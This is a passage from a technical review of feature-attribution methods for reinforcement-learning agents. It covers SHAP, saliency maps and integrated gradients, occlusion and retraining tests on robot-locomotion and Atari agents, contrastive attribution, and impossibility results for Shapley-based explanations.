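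For its own version of the sanity check, the study compares how often altering the top stop changes the decision in a trained policy and in one with random weights. With graph-based networks, the trained policy changed its decision about four times as often. With a standard attention network, the rates were 47% for the trained policy and 27% for the random one, a ratio of only 1.7, which the study attributes to the network's architecture. Near-ties between actions could be another cause. The alteration changed the log-probability of the random attention network's chosen action by only 0.01 on average, so many of its decisions may have been close enough for a trivial change to reverse.

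Retraining the same kind of network from a different random start gave the same top-ranked stop only about half the time. Two policies with similar results may rely on different stops, so this disagreement is not necessarily a flaw in the attribution methods.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeat their main results with several attribution methods rather than choosing one. They add up the scores for each object on the screen, such as the ball or the bricks. They also use the same recorded inputs throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the agent's weights. This resembles a sanity check, except that the weights change through learning. In Breakout, the bricks' share of the credit rose from about 25% to 60% when one type of agent had a larger memory of past steps to learn from.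 Because agreement between methods could also come from a shared flaw, they then checked such differences against how the agents played in altered games.

Work on image classifiers points to the same weaknesses as the Atari results. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often distinguish poorly between valid and random attribution maps, and that the altered images tend to fall outside the range the classifier was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the hidden patches and what replaces their pixels.

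For classifiers, researchers can avoid unfamiliar inputs by removing the top-ranked features from the training data and retraining the model. Retraining is less convincing for agents because, as Beechey and colleagues noted, an agent retrained on fewer inputs may behave nothing like the original.

A direct solution would be to test attribution methods on a system whose workings are fully known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software that allows gradient calculations. Their version reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can trace how a joystick movement affects the screen and compare this with what a gradient method highlights, though Maier and colleagues have so far made this comparison only in a small qualitative study. However, researchers still don't know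 which pixels made a trained agent move the joystick, because the known mechanism is the console's, not the agent's.

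## Tests that run the agent again with a feature hidden or the scene changed

An offline test can show that hiding a reading changes an agent's action, but not whether the new action does harm. A walking robot that pushes too hard with one leg may recover at the next step or fall over. To find out, researchers hide a reading or change the environment, then run the agent through whole episodes again. The return shows the combined effect of all the altered actions.

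### Hiding one reading at a time

In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether hiding the readings with the highest SHAP scores hurts an agent's performance the most. They trained one agent for each of six tasks. One was a version of Lunar Lander with continuously adjustable engines. In the other five, a simulated robot must apply torque to its joints to move forward as fast as possible.

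Each joint or engine has its own set of SHAP values, so the researchers first had to combine them into one number per reading. For reading $j$ and action $a_i$, they averaged the absolute SHAP values over $N$ states. They then divided by $\sigma(a_i)$, the standard deviation of that action, and averaged over all $A$ actions:

$$\mathrm{FI}_j=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a_i}\bigr|$$

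Suppose a lander's vertical speed has an average absolute score of 0.30 for the main engine and 0.05 for the side engines, and the standard deviations of the two actions are 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing each score by its action's standard deviation gives 0.5 and 0.1, and the average of these, 0.3, is the importance of vertical speed. The division keeps an action with a wide range from dominating the result. The formula still gives every action equal weight, even if one affects the return far more than another.

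The researchers calculated the importance of each reading from 1,000 states. They then replaced one reading with its average value at every time step, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and repeated this for each of the other readings. If importance predicts how much the agent's performance suffers when a reading is hidden, hiding more important readings should result in lower returns, and the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

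| Task | Readings | Actions | Return with all readings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (a chain of links in a fluid) | 8 | 2 | 354 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah (half of a running animal) | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

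In Swimmer, importance accounts for 83% of the variation in return. In Walker, Ant and HalfCheetah it accounts for less than half, and hiding a low-ranked reading often lowers the return more than hiding a high-ranked one. In Hopper, importance has almost no relation to the return.

Each correlation comes from a single agent and, in the smallest tasks, only eight readings. If the readings were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.97 to −0.30 for Lunar Lander and from −0.81 to −0.07 for HalfCheetah. These intervals overlap widely, so the table is weak evidence that importance predicts harm better in simple tasks than in complex ones.

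### Whether more background data would help

Inaccurate SHAP values could also weaken a correlation, so Engelhardt and colleagues examined one source of error, the background data that KernelSHAP uses to fill in unknown readings. They collected about 10,000 states for each robot and 1,700 for Lunar Lander from ten recorded episodes. They reduced each collection to between 1 and 1,000 states by random sampling or by clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. They compared the SHAP values from each smaller set with those from 1,000 background states, repeating every run five times.

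With random draws, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_b}$, where $N_b$ is the number of background states. This is the usual rate for an average of independent samples. Clustering was more accurate in all six tasks. According to the fitted curves, the error in Lunar Lander was 0.16 standard deviations of the action with ten random states and 0.08 with ten cluster centres. In Ant, the errors were 0.08 and 0.04.

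Five background states were enough to bring the error well below the spread of the SHAP values themselves, which the researchers treated as the largest tolerable error. This surprised them because the robots have so many readings to fill in. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, while explaining 1,000 states could take hours, so clustering is usually worth doing.

The correlations in the table used 1,000 background states, so a shortage of background data is unlikely to explain the Hopper result. But the experiment can't rule out other errors, such as distortion from impossible combinations of readings. KernelSHAP fills in readings off-manifold however large the background set is, so any such distortion would also affect the reference values.

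### Why a low-ranked reading can keep a robot upright

Hiding any one of Hopper's 11 readings cut the return to nearly the same low level, so an importance score can't predict which one is worse to hide.

Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the episodes in which hiding a low-ranked reading led to a low return. In every one, either the robot fell, as when Ant landed on its back, or the episode was stopped because a reading left the range that the environment defines as healthy. The researchers suspect that such failures are more common in unstable tasks like Hopper, where the robot can fall, than in Swimmer, where it can't. They also suggest that SHAP may handle interactions between features poorly, but they tested neither idea.

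Averaging may be another reason. One reading might change a joint's torque by 0.5 in one step out of a hundred, to correct a stumble, and have no effect otherwise. Its average effect would be 0.005. A second reading might change the torque by 0.1 in every step to adjust the robot's stride, which would make its average effect 20 times as large. Yet hiding the first reading would make the robot fall at its first stumble, while hiding the second would only slow it down.

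The robot may also fall because its policy receives unfamiliar inputs. If the torso angle stays at its average while the angular velocity shows that the torso is tipping over, the policy receives a combination that didn't occur in training. Offline tests have the same problem, but running the agent makes it worse because one odd action puts the robot in an odd posture, and then even the unaltered readings take unfamiliar values. The final return can't show how much of the damage came from missing information and how much from this chain of errors.

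The SHAP values explain the torques, while the blinding test measures the return, so a weak correlation between them doesn't prove that the SHAP values are wrong about the torques. Engelhardt and colleagues considered using the return as the characteristic function, but left this for later because it needs more computation. Even the outcome scores that Beechey and Şimşek approximate would not match the blinding test exactly, because those scores are defined for an agent that lacks a feature only in the state under study and sees every feature in all other states.

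An average return can mislead. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of Swimmer's front tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, with few in between, so the average described neither kind. Swimmer moves by swinging its tip from side to side while its rear joint swings the opposite way. Without the angle, the agent still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing and so can't distinguish them. If the agent chooses the action for the wrong end, the robot stops.

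### Features that are harmless to lose one at a time

Hiding one reading at a time from an agent can make every reading look unnecessary. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several readings together often ruined the agent's performance even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. Likewise, the car with two interchangeable obstacle sensors can still brake when one sensor is hidden, but not when both are.

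Kim and Park measure such dependence in their robot policy by comparing four sets of runs. Let $V(S)$ be the share of runs in which the robot succeeds when it has the inputs in $S$ and substitutes for the rest. For an early input $i$ and a later input $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{i,j}=\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S\cup\{j\})+V(S)\bigr]$$

averaged over different sets $S$ of other inputs. If the robot always succeeds with either input and always fails without both, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value is a sign that one input can stand in for the other. If the robot needs both inputs, the value is +1.

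For pairs with a negative interaction, replacing the early input made the later one contribute about 3.3 times as much to success. The robot could sometimes make up for the loss without returning its arm to the original path. An offline test would show only the changed movement, not the recovery. Kim and Park detected the recovery because they took new camera images and position readings from the altered scene at every decision instead of reusing recorded ones. To credit inputs that can replace each other, they also estimated each input's Shapley value for success from 128 random orderings of the inputs.

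### Retraining without a feature

To test whether hopping requires all 11 readings, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents from scratch, each with one reading fixed at zero. Most reached a return of at least about 3,000, but agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity did worse. None of the new agents matched the original agent's return of 3,660.

The new agents could learn to use other readings in place of the missing one, whereas the original agent lost a reading it had always had. Most of Hopper's readings are therefore useful for the task but replaceable, even though the original policy collapses without them. The importance scores correlated at only 0.21 with the new agents' returns. Engelhardt and colleagues had not expected a close match, because the scores describe the original policy.

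*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed with a simulated four-legged robot that retraining can test whether an attribution method is good at choosing sensors. The researchers trained policies to trot, bound and get up after a fall, then used integrated gradients to rank nine groups of sensor readings, 64 readings in all. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity together received about 80% of the total importance.

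They then trained new policies on two to four of these groups, depending on the skill. These policies performed 94.7% as well as policies with all nine groups at getting up, 99.1% as well at trotting and 93.7% as well at bounding. Policies that received only the five low-ranked groups trotted at 11.7% of the full speed and bounded at 5.9%. One policy with only low-ranked readings got up about as well as the others, but training for that skill succeeded far less often.

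The large gap in speed is good evidence that the ranking identified useful sensors for trotting and bounding. It is less convincing that the policies with fewer readings performed about as well as the full ones, because they began training from specially designed poses rather than random ones, which may explain some of their success. Yu and colleagues also did not test randomly chosen groups of readings, so it is unclear how much the ranking improves on chance.

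Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it shows which information is sufficient to learn a task, not which information an existing policy uses. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors and its policy brakes only in response to the first. An engineer could remove that sensor, retrain the policy on the second and get equally good braking, even though the original policy could not brake without the first.

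### Jumps in SHAP values over an episode

SHAP values also change from one step to the next, and these changes are easy to over-interpret. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the values for about 70 steps of Swimmer, which has two motorised joints. One velocity reading from the front tip contributed strongly to the first joint's torque and little to the second's. Its SHAP value for the first joint fell steeply around step 10 and rose steeply around step 25. An observer might conclude that the reading had suddenly switched from helping the movement to hindering it.

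The researchers warn that this interpretation is wrong. A joint's scores add up to its torque minus the average torque, so their sum changes sign when the torque reverses direction. The score of a reading that makes a large contribution usually has to change sign too.

A one-line policy shows the same effect. Let the torque be $0.8v$, where the velocity $v$ averages zero. The SHAP value of $v$ is then also $0.8v$. If $v$ goes from 1 to −1, its SHAP value drops from +0.8 to −0.8, although the policy uses the velocity in the same way. The sign shows the direction in which the velocity pushed the torque, but not whether that push was good for the robot.

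### Testing claims about Atari agents by changing the game

Researchers tell similar stories about saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues selected the 46 claims they examined from a set of 90 papers. All 46 were claims that the agent was focusing on a highlighted area, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Some of the claims could never be refuted. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could count against that.

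Two of the three claims with further evidence came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents were memorising. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent did not collect it. In *Space Invaders*, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear the ships.

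To make such tests routine, Atrey and colleagues suggest that every claim should state the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves its paddle to send the ball there.

They also distinguish three ways of altering a screen:

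- **Distortion** changes pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch to make a saliency map is an example.
- **A semantics-preserving change** alters the game but keeps the concept under test. A mirrored wall still has a tunnel.
- **A fat-hand change** alters the concept as well, for example by moving the player somewhere else entirely.

The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that let them set the positions of objects. The game then drew the altered screen, so it had none of the blurs or blank squares of an offline test. They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state, they made three kinds of map, based on gradients, blurred patches and hidden objects.

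In Breakout, the wall was mirrored and also moved sideways in small steps. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so its strength depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Because the game always unfolds in the same way, this suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers tested the idea by resetting the score every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or counting it down from 3,000. Each change hurt the agent's performance to a different degree, usually because the agent died early, but the score's salience followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. In the maps made by hiding objects, changes in salience correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27.

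Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these four correlations is statistically significant, but their table shows that three are. This makes little difference, because even a weak correlation can be significant over about a thousand time steps. More importantly, the maps were partly right, since the agent's early deaths show that the score did influence it. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play with a wrong one.

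The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the blur-based maps showed a weak negative correlation between distance and salience for all five enemies (−0.19 to −0.32). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied during normal play probably produced the original pattern.

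### Whether the map or its reader is at fault

A saliency map may still be accurate when an experiment refutes a claim based on it. The map shows how an output responds to changes in the pixels of one screen, while the idea that the agent "aims at tunnels" is the viewer's interpretation. Suppose a Breakout agent has only dug tunnels on the left and has learned nothing about tunnels on the right. A faithful map should then highlight tunnels on the left but not those on the right. Testing the agent with tunnels on the right would refute the general claim that it aims at tunnels, but would not show that the map was inaccurate.

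Atrey and colleagues accept that an agent may divide up the screen differently from a person. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without further evidence. This holds whether the map is wrong or the reader misinterprets it, because relying on the map alone would be misleading in both cases. A researcher would need an offline test of the same map to tell which is at fault. If the highlighted pixels do drive the output on that screen but the claim drawn from the map still fails, the reader has inferred too much from it.

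Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues both formed and checked their hypotheses by manually inspecting the maps. This is partly fair. In the tunnel and enemy experiments, Atrey and colleagues checked whether the highlights moved, but not whether the agent aimed at the new tunnel or dodged the nearer enemy. However, they measured the highlights numerically, and in the score experiment they also measured the reward.

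### Pong without a reliable opponent

A test in Pong is more direct because it measures how well the agent plays. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made importance maps for trained agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show that the agents were tracking everything that matters.

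The researchers also trained agents whose decisions they could read as a decision tree. In the state they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and the ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play.

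They then trained readable agents without any information about the opponent. These agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent, so the task doesn't require seeing the opponent. As with Hopper, the original agents depended on information that new agents could do without.

The maps were partly right here too. They highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the test confirmed that the paddle mattered, but they did not show that the agents were using it as a substitute for the ball. Hiding only the ball would help settle whether the highlight on the ball was misleading.

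A drop in score could also mean that the altered game is harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) checked this in *HackAtari* by training agents on altered games as well as on the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on normal Pong dropped from 16.0 points to −12.6 in this version, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1, so it is not too hard to learn.

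The same control gives a different result in other games, such as the platform game Kangaroo. Removing the enemies made the game much easier for people, whose average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. Agents trained on the original game fell from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained on the easier version also scored 0. The researchers explain that the agents had earned their points in other ways and had never been rewarded for walking safely to the goal. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence of what they relied on than the failure in Pong.

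Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to 17 games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They argue that only a changed environment, not an importance map, can expose such shortcuts. They prefer changes that make a game simpler, because a drop in score is then hard to attribute to difficulty. In a study with 128 people, average scores rose on 13 of 15 altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary neural agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

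The contrast is striking, but the human scores may be slightly inflated because participants always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. A change that makes a game simpler for a person can also make it unfamiliar to a network. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still, which an agent would never have seen in training. A low score there shows that the agent can't adapt to the change, but not which feature it was relying on. The Pong result is more specific because the researchers were testing for a particular shortcut and changed only the opponent's behaviour.

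### Changing the network instead of the screen

Researchers can avoid showing the agent unfamiliar screens by editing the network's weights to suppress its response to a feature, instead of changing the image. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) describes this for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must avoid hazards and reach a coin. The researchers used attribution to find which patterns of activity in a hidden layer affected the agent's value estimate. One pattern responded to buzzsaws, a stationary hazard. They edited the weights to suppress that pattern and ran the agent on 10,000 levels.

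The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, but also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, which may explain some of the second increase.

The attribution had thus found a part of the network that the agent used to avoid buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit increased these losses by only about 39% as much as invisibility did, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution had missed.

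## Why a good ranking can misdescribe a single decision

An attribution can fail tests like these even when every one of its scores is correct. Suppose a car observes two on/off features, A and B, and both are on. Its policy gives each action a score and takes the action with the higher one:

$$\text{brake}=5A+B,\qquad \text{drive}=5A+0.5$$

With both features off as the baseline, A contributes 5 to the braking score and B contributes 1. The ranking is right about that number, because losing A would lower it five times as much as losing B. But it is wrong about which feature the decision depends on:

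| Features on | Braking score | Driving score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 5.5 | Brake |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | Brake |
| A only | 5 | 5.5 | Drive |

Removing A lowers both scores equally, so the car still brakes. Removing B reverses the decision.

### Attributing the difference between two actions

Contrastive attribution explains why a policy took one action rather than another by attributing the difference between their scores to the input features. Here that difference is $B-0.5$, so A gets 0 and B gets 1.

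This needs no new software. Because Shapley values are linear,

$$\phi_i(f_a-f_{a'})=\phi_i(f_a)-\phi_i(f_{a'})$$

so an analyst who has SHAP values for both actions can subtract one set from the other. The same works for integrated gradients. It doesn't work once someone has taken absolute values, or for noise sensitivity, which merges all the actions into one score.

With more than two actions, the result depends on the rival. Suppose the car can also steer away, with a score of $2A+0.5$.

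| Output explained | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Braking score alone | 5 | 1 |
| Braking minus driving | 0 | 1 |
| Braking minus steering | 3 | 1 |
| Braking minus the average of all three | 1 | 0.67 |

The last row is the advantage, the quantity that separated SARFA from occlusion in Pac-Man. It also ranks A first, although only B separates braking from the runner-up action. Someone who wants to know what could have changed the decision should start with the runner-up, and check the other actions if their scores are close. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to stated assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a policy, the report should also name the action used for comparison.

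An action's probability depends on the scores of the other actions, so explaining the probability takes them into account. If a softmax turns the braking and driving scores into probabilities, the car brakes with probability 0.62 when B is on and 0.38 when B is off, regardless of A. The problem in the opening example therefore mainly affects explanations of raw scores and Q-values. With three or more actions, however, a probability combines the comparisons with all the other actions into one number.

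### Direction, interactions, thresholds and averages

A ranking by absolute value can also give first place to a feature that opposed the action. Suppose the score for braking exceeds the score for driving by $2P-3Q+2R$, and all three features equal 1. The car brakes by a margin of 1, and Q ranks first. But Q favored driving, and removing it would widen the margin to 4. Removing either P or R would make the car drive.

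Even signed scores don't show how features combine. In the car with two interchangeable obstacle sensors, each sensor has a Shapley value of 0.4. The values would be the same in a car that braked with probability 0.9 if it had both sensors and 0.1 otherwise, even though losing either sensor would nearly eliminate braking in that car. Kim and Park's interaction measure distinguishes the two cars, giving −0.8 for the original and +0.8 for the new one. This case is small enough not to need *Sum-of-Parts*, but larger ones need scores for whole groups of features.

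That 2023 paper on self-explaining networks proves that scores for single features cannot describe some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but scores for groups can.

A ranking also doesn't show whether removing a feature would change the decision. If the driving score were $5A-3$ instead of $5A+0.5$, the contrastive scores would still be 0 for A and 1 for B, but the car would brake with or without B. To tell these cases apart, we also need the margin between the two actions' scores. In the original example the margin is 0.5, so removing B's contribution of 1 reverses the decision.

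Averaging over many states hides where these reversals happen. B can have a contrastive score of 1 in each of a thousand states but change the action in only one, because the margin is wide in the others. An average can also hide a reading that matters only during a rare stumble, which may be one reason for the weak result in Hopper. An analyst can instead list the states where removing a feature changes the action. Interpreting signs over time requires the same care, as the misread jumps in Swimmer's SHAP values showed.

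### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby states

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these limits apply to whole families of methods. They consider a user who wants to know how a network's output would change if one feature moved slightly. For example, would the lander's main-engine score rise or fall if the craft were descending a little faster? Their theorem has four premises:

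- The user sees only the attribution for the current state, and must use it to choose between two possible local behaviours, such as rising and falling.
- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline data. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
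- The feature varies continuously, and some of the baseline data lie outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The network comes from a class flexible enough to combine either local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these premises, for any local behaviour and any number, some network in the class has that behaviour and gives the feature exactly that score. No rule for interpreting the score can then guarantee better results than guessing:

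$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all networks in the class. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for each.

A feature's score can depend on what the network does far from the current state. Suppose a network has one input, and its output is 0.5 at the current state and averages 0.5 over the nearby half of the baseline data. If the output averages 0.1 over the distant half, the overall average is 0.3 and the feature scores +0.2. If it averages 0.9 there, the overall average is 0.7 and the feature scores −0.2. Either score is possible whether the output is rising or falling near the current state.

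The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that people misread half of all trained networks. It also doesn't cover on/off features such as A and B, or linear models, for which these methods recover the local behaviour exactly. It doesn't apply to a plain gradient either, which is a reliable way to answer the question for small enough changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examine average performance, using the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models. For example, with $a=1$, $n=2$ and baseline inputs of −0.8 and 0.8, the score is −0.64 although the slope is +1. But their condition on the baseline is too weak to guarantee this range. A single baseline input of 0.775 satisfies it, and the signs then disagree in only about 2% of models with $n=2$.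 The range does hold if the baseline inputs average zero.

In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of numeric records and three of images. They then tested whether attribution methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They considered changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on numeric records, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

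Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly, by changing the feature and running the network again. If the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, their formula for detecting a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, using $n$ random trials, is

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten features changed together, a sensitivity above 90% is estimated to take about 20,000 trials. Analysts can run that many trials for most policies, though the altered readings may form a state that never occurs.

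*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by drawing values for unknown features from a narrow distribution around the current state instead of from distant background data. It uses the variance of the output as the characteristic function, so a feature is important if fixing it makes the output vary less. This largely removes the dependence on behaviour far from the current state, but the score no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For a linear model, a feature with weight $w_i$ scores $-w_i^2\operatorname{Var}(X_i)$, whether the weight is positive or negative. The method also does not specify a rival action for comparison. Applied to the braking score with equal noise on both features, it would give A 25 times as much importance as B.

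A separate impossibility result concerns rankings that are meant to hold for every retrained version of a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, start from the fact that two equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that follows each model must then change with retraining, and one that never changes must contradict a model or leave the features tied. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That suits a claim about a task, but an engineer with one finished policy needs to know what that policy does, and an average over other policies could obscure it. (They also summarise Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from such methods.)

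### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a different objection, which applies even to exact Shapley values. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee an output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the opening example, B alone guarantees braking, so B is relevant and A is not. They also define a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features whose change can alter the output, which here is again B alone.

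Their main example has four on/off readings. The output is 1 if reading 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 means braking. With all four readings off, the car drives on. Switching on reading 2, 3 or 4 would make it brake, but switching on reading 1 would change nothing. Reading 1 is therefore irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms:

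$$\phi_1\approx 0.172,\qquad \phi_2=\phi_3=\phi_4\approx -0.120$$

These values are calculated as if all 16 combinations were equally likely. Learning only that reading 1 is off doubles the probability of braking from 3/16 to 3/8. Reading 1 therefore gets credit, even though it makes no difference to braking when the other three readings are off.

Reading 1 neither keeps the car driving nor could make it brake. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject the defence that its positive sign marks it as a reason to brake, which the car didn't do. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features and found cases where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

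| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The published percentages, in the middle column, give the share of functions for which the problem occurs on at least one of their 16 inputs. The right-hand column divides the published number of cases by all 1,048,544 function-input pairs, and is a better guide to how often a single explanation would go wrong. Neither column describes trained policies, which are not random functions and do not receive every input equally often.

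A relevant feature can score zero because its contributions cancel. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two readings, both on. The output is 1 whenever reading 1 is on. When it is off, the output is 1.5 if reading 2 is on and −0.5 if it is off. Reading 1 alone guarantees the current output of 1. But learning it raises the expected output by 0.25 if reading 2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if reading 2 is known, so its Shapley value is 0. Reading 2 gets 0.25. (The example requires outputs of 1 and 1.5 to count as different. The paper sets a tolerance of 0.5, under which its own rule would treat them as the same, and reading 2 would then be relevant too.)

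Critics have replied that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a score of zero for a decisive feature will mislead people whatever the score was meant to measure. Both points are sound. Zero is the correct average change in expected output, but it is the wrong answer for someone who asks which reading determined the decision.

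### Changing the characteristic function

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the characteristic function is at fault, not Shapley's formula. They propose setting $v(C)$ to 1 if the features in $C$ guarantee the same output and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then always zero if the feature is irrelevant and positive otherwise.

| Example | Usual Shapley values | Values with the new function |
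|---|---|---|
| A and B, explaining the braking score or choice | 5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Four readings, all off | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Two readings, the first decisive | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Two sensors, either one enough | 0.4, 0.4 | ½, ½ |
| Two sensors, both needed | 0.4, 0.4 | ½, ½ |

The new function corrects the first three examples. It still doesn't distinguish cases where one sensor is enough from cases where both are necessary, and it never gives negative scores, so it can't identify a feature that opposed the action. A feature that lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.6 also gets no credit if the chosen action is the only output considered and it doesn't change.

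These values are also harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, while the new ones are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Létoffé and colleagues therefore tried a function that is easier to compute, the probability that the output stays the same. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, and the modified version never did. However, for a model with only two outputs, the easier function has the same flaw as the original.

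*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) made the stricter function practical by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. On ten datasets of records and one of handwritten digits, its rankings had almost nothing in common with those from the SHAP software. The disagreement alone can't show which ranking is better. Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If no other recorded state shares a lander's exact speed, speed alone will appear to guarantee the action. The paper's software lets users decide which values count as similar to allow for this, but the scores then depend on that decision.

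### Tests with a known answer, from outside reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured some of these errors on systems where they know the right answer or can find it by intervening. None of the systems below is a reinforcement-learning policy, so the error rates may be different for policies.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets a network's weights by hand, because a network trained on carefully designed data may still ignore features it was supposed to use. In one check, a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only objects near the edge of the image. The hand-built network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports whichever colour is most common. Every pixel of the reported colour counts equally in its favour, and pixels of rival colours count against it.

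DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but often got their signs wrong, giving positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of a similar colour. A user could trust the map to show where the evidence was, but not which answer it supported. One such failure is enough to show that the method isn't reliable for every network. The failure may be less common in trained networks, which rarely contain units that respond to a single exact colour.

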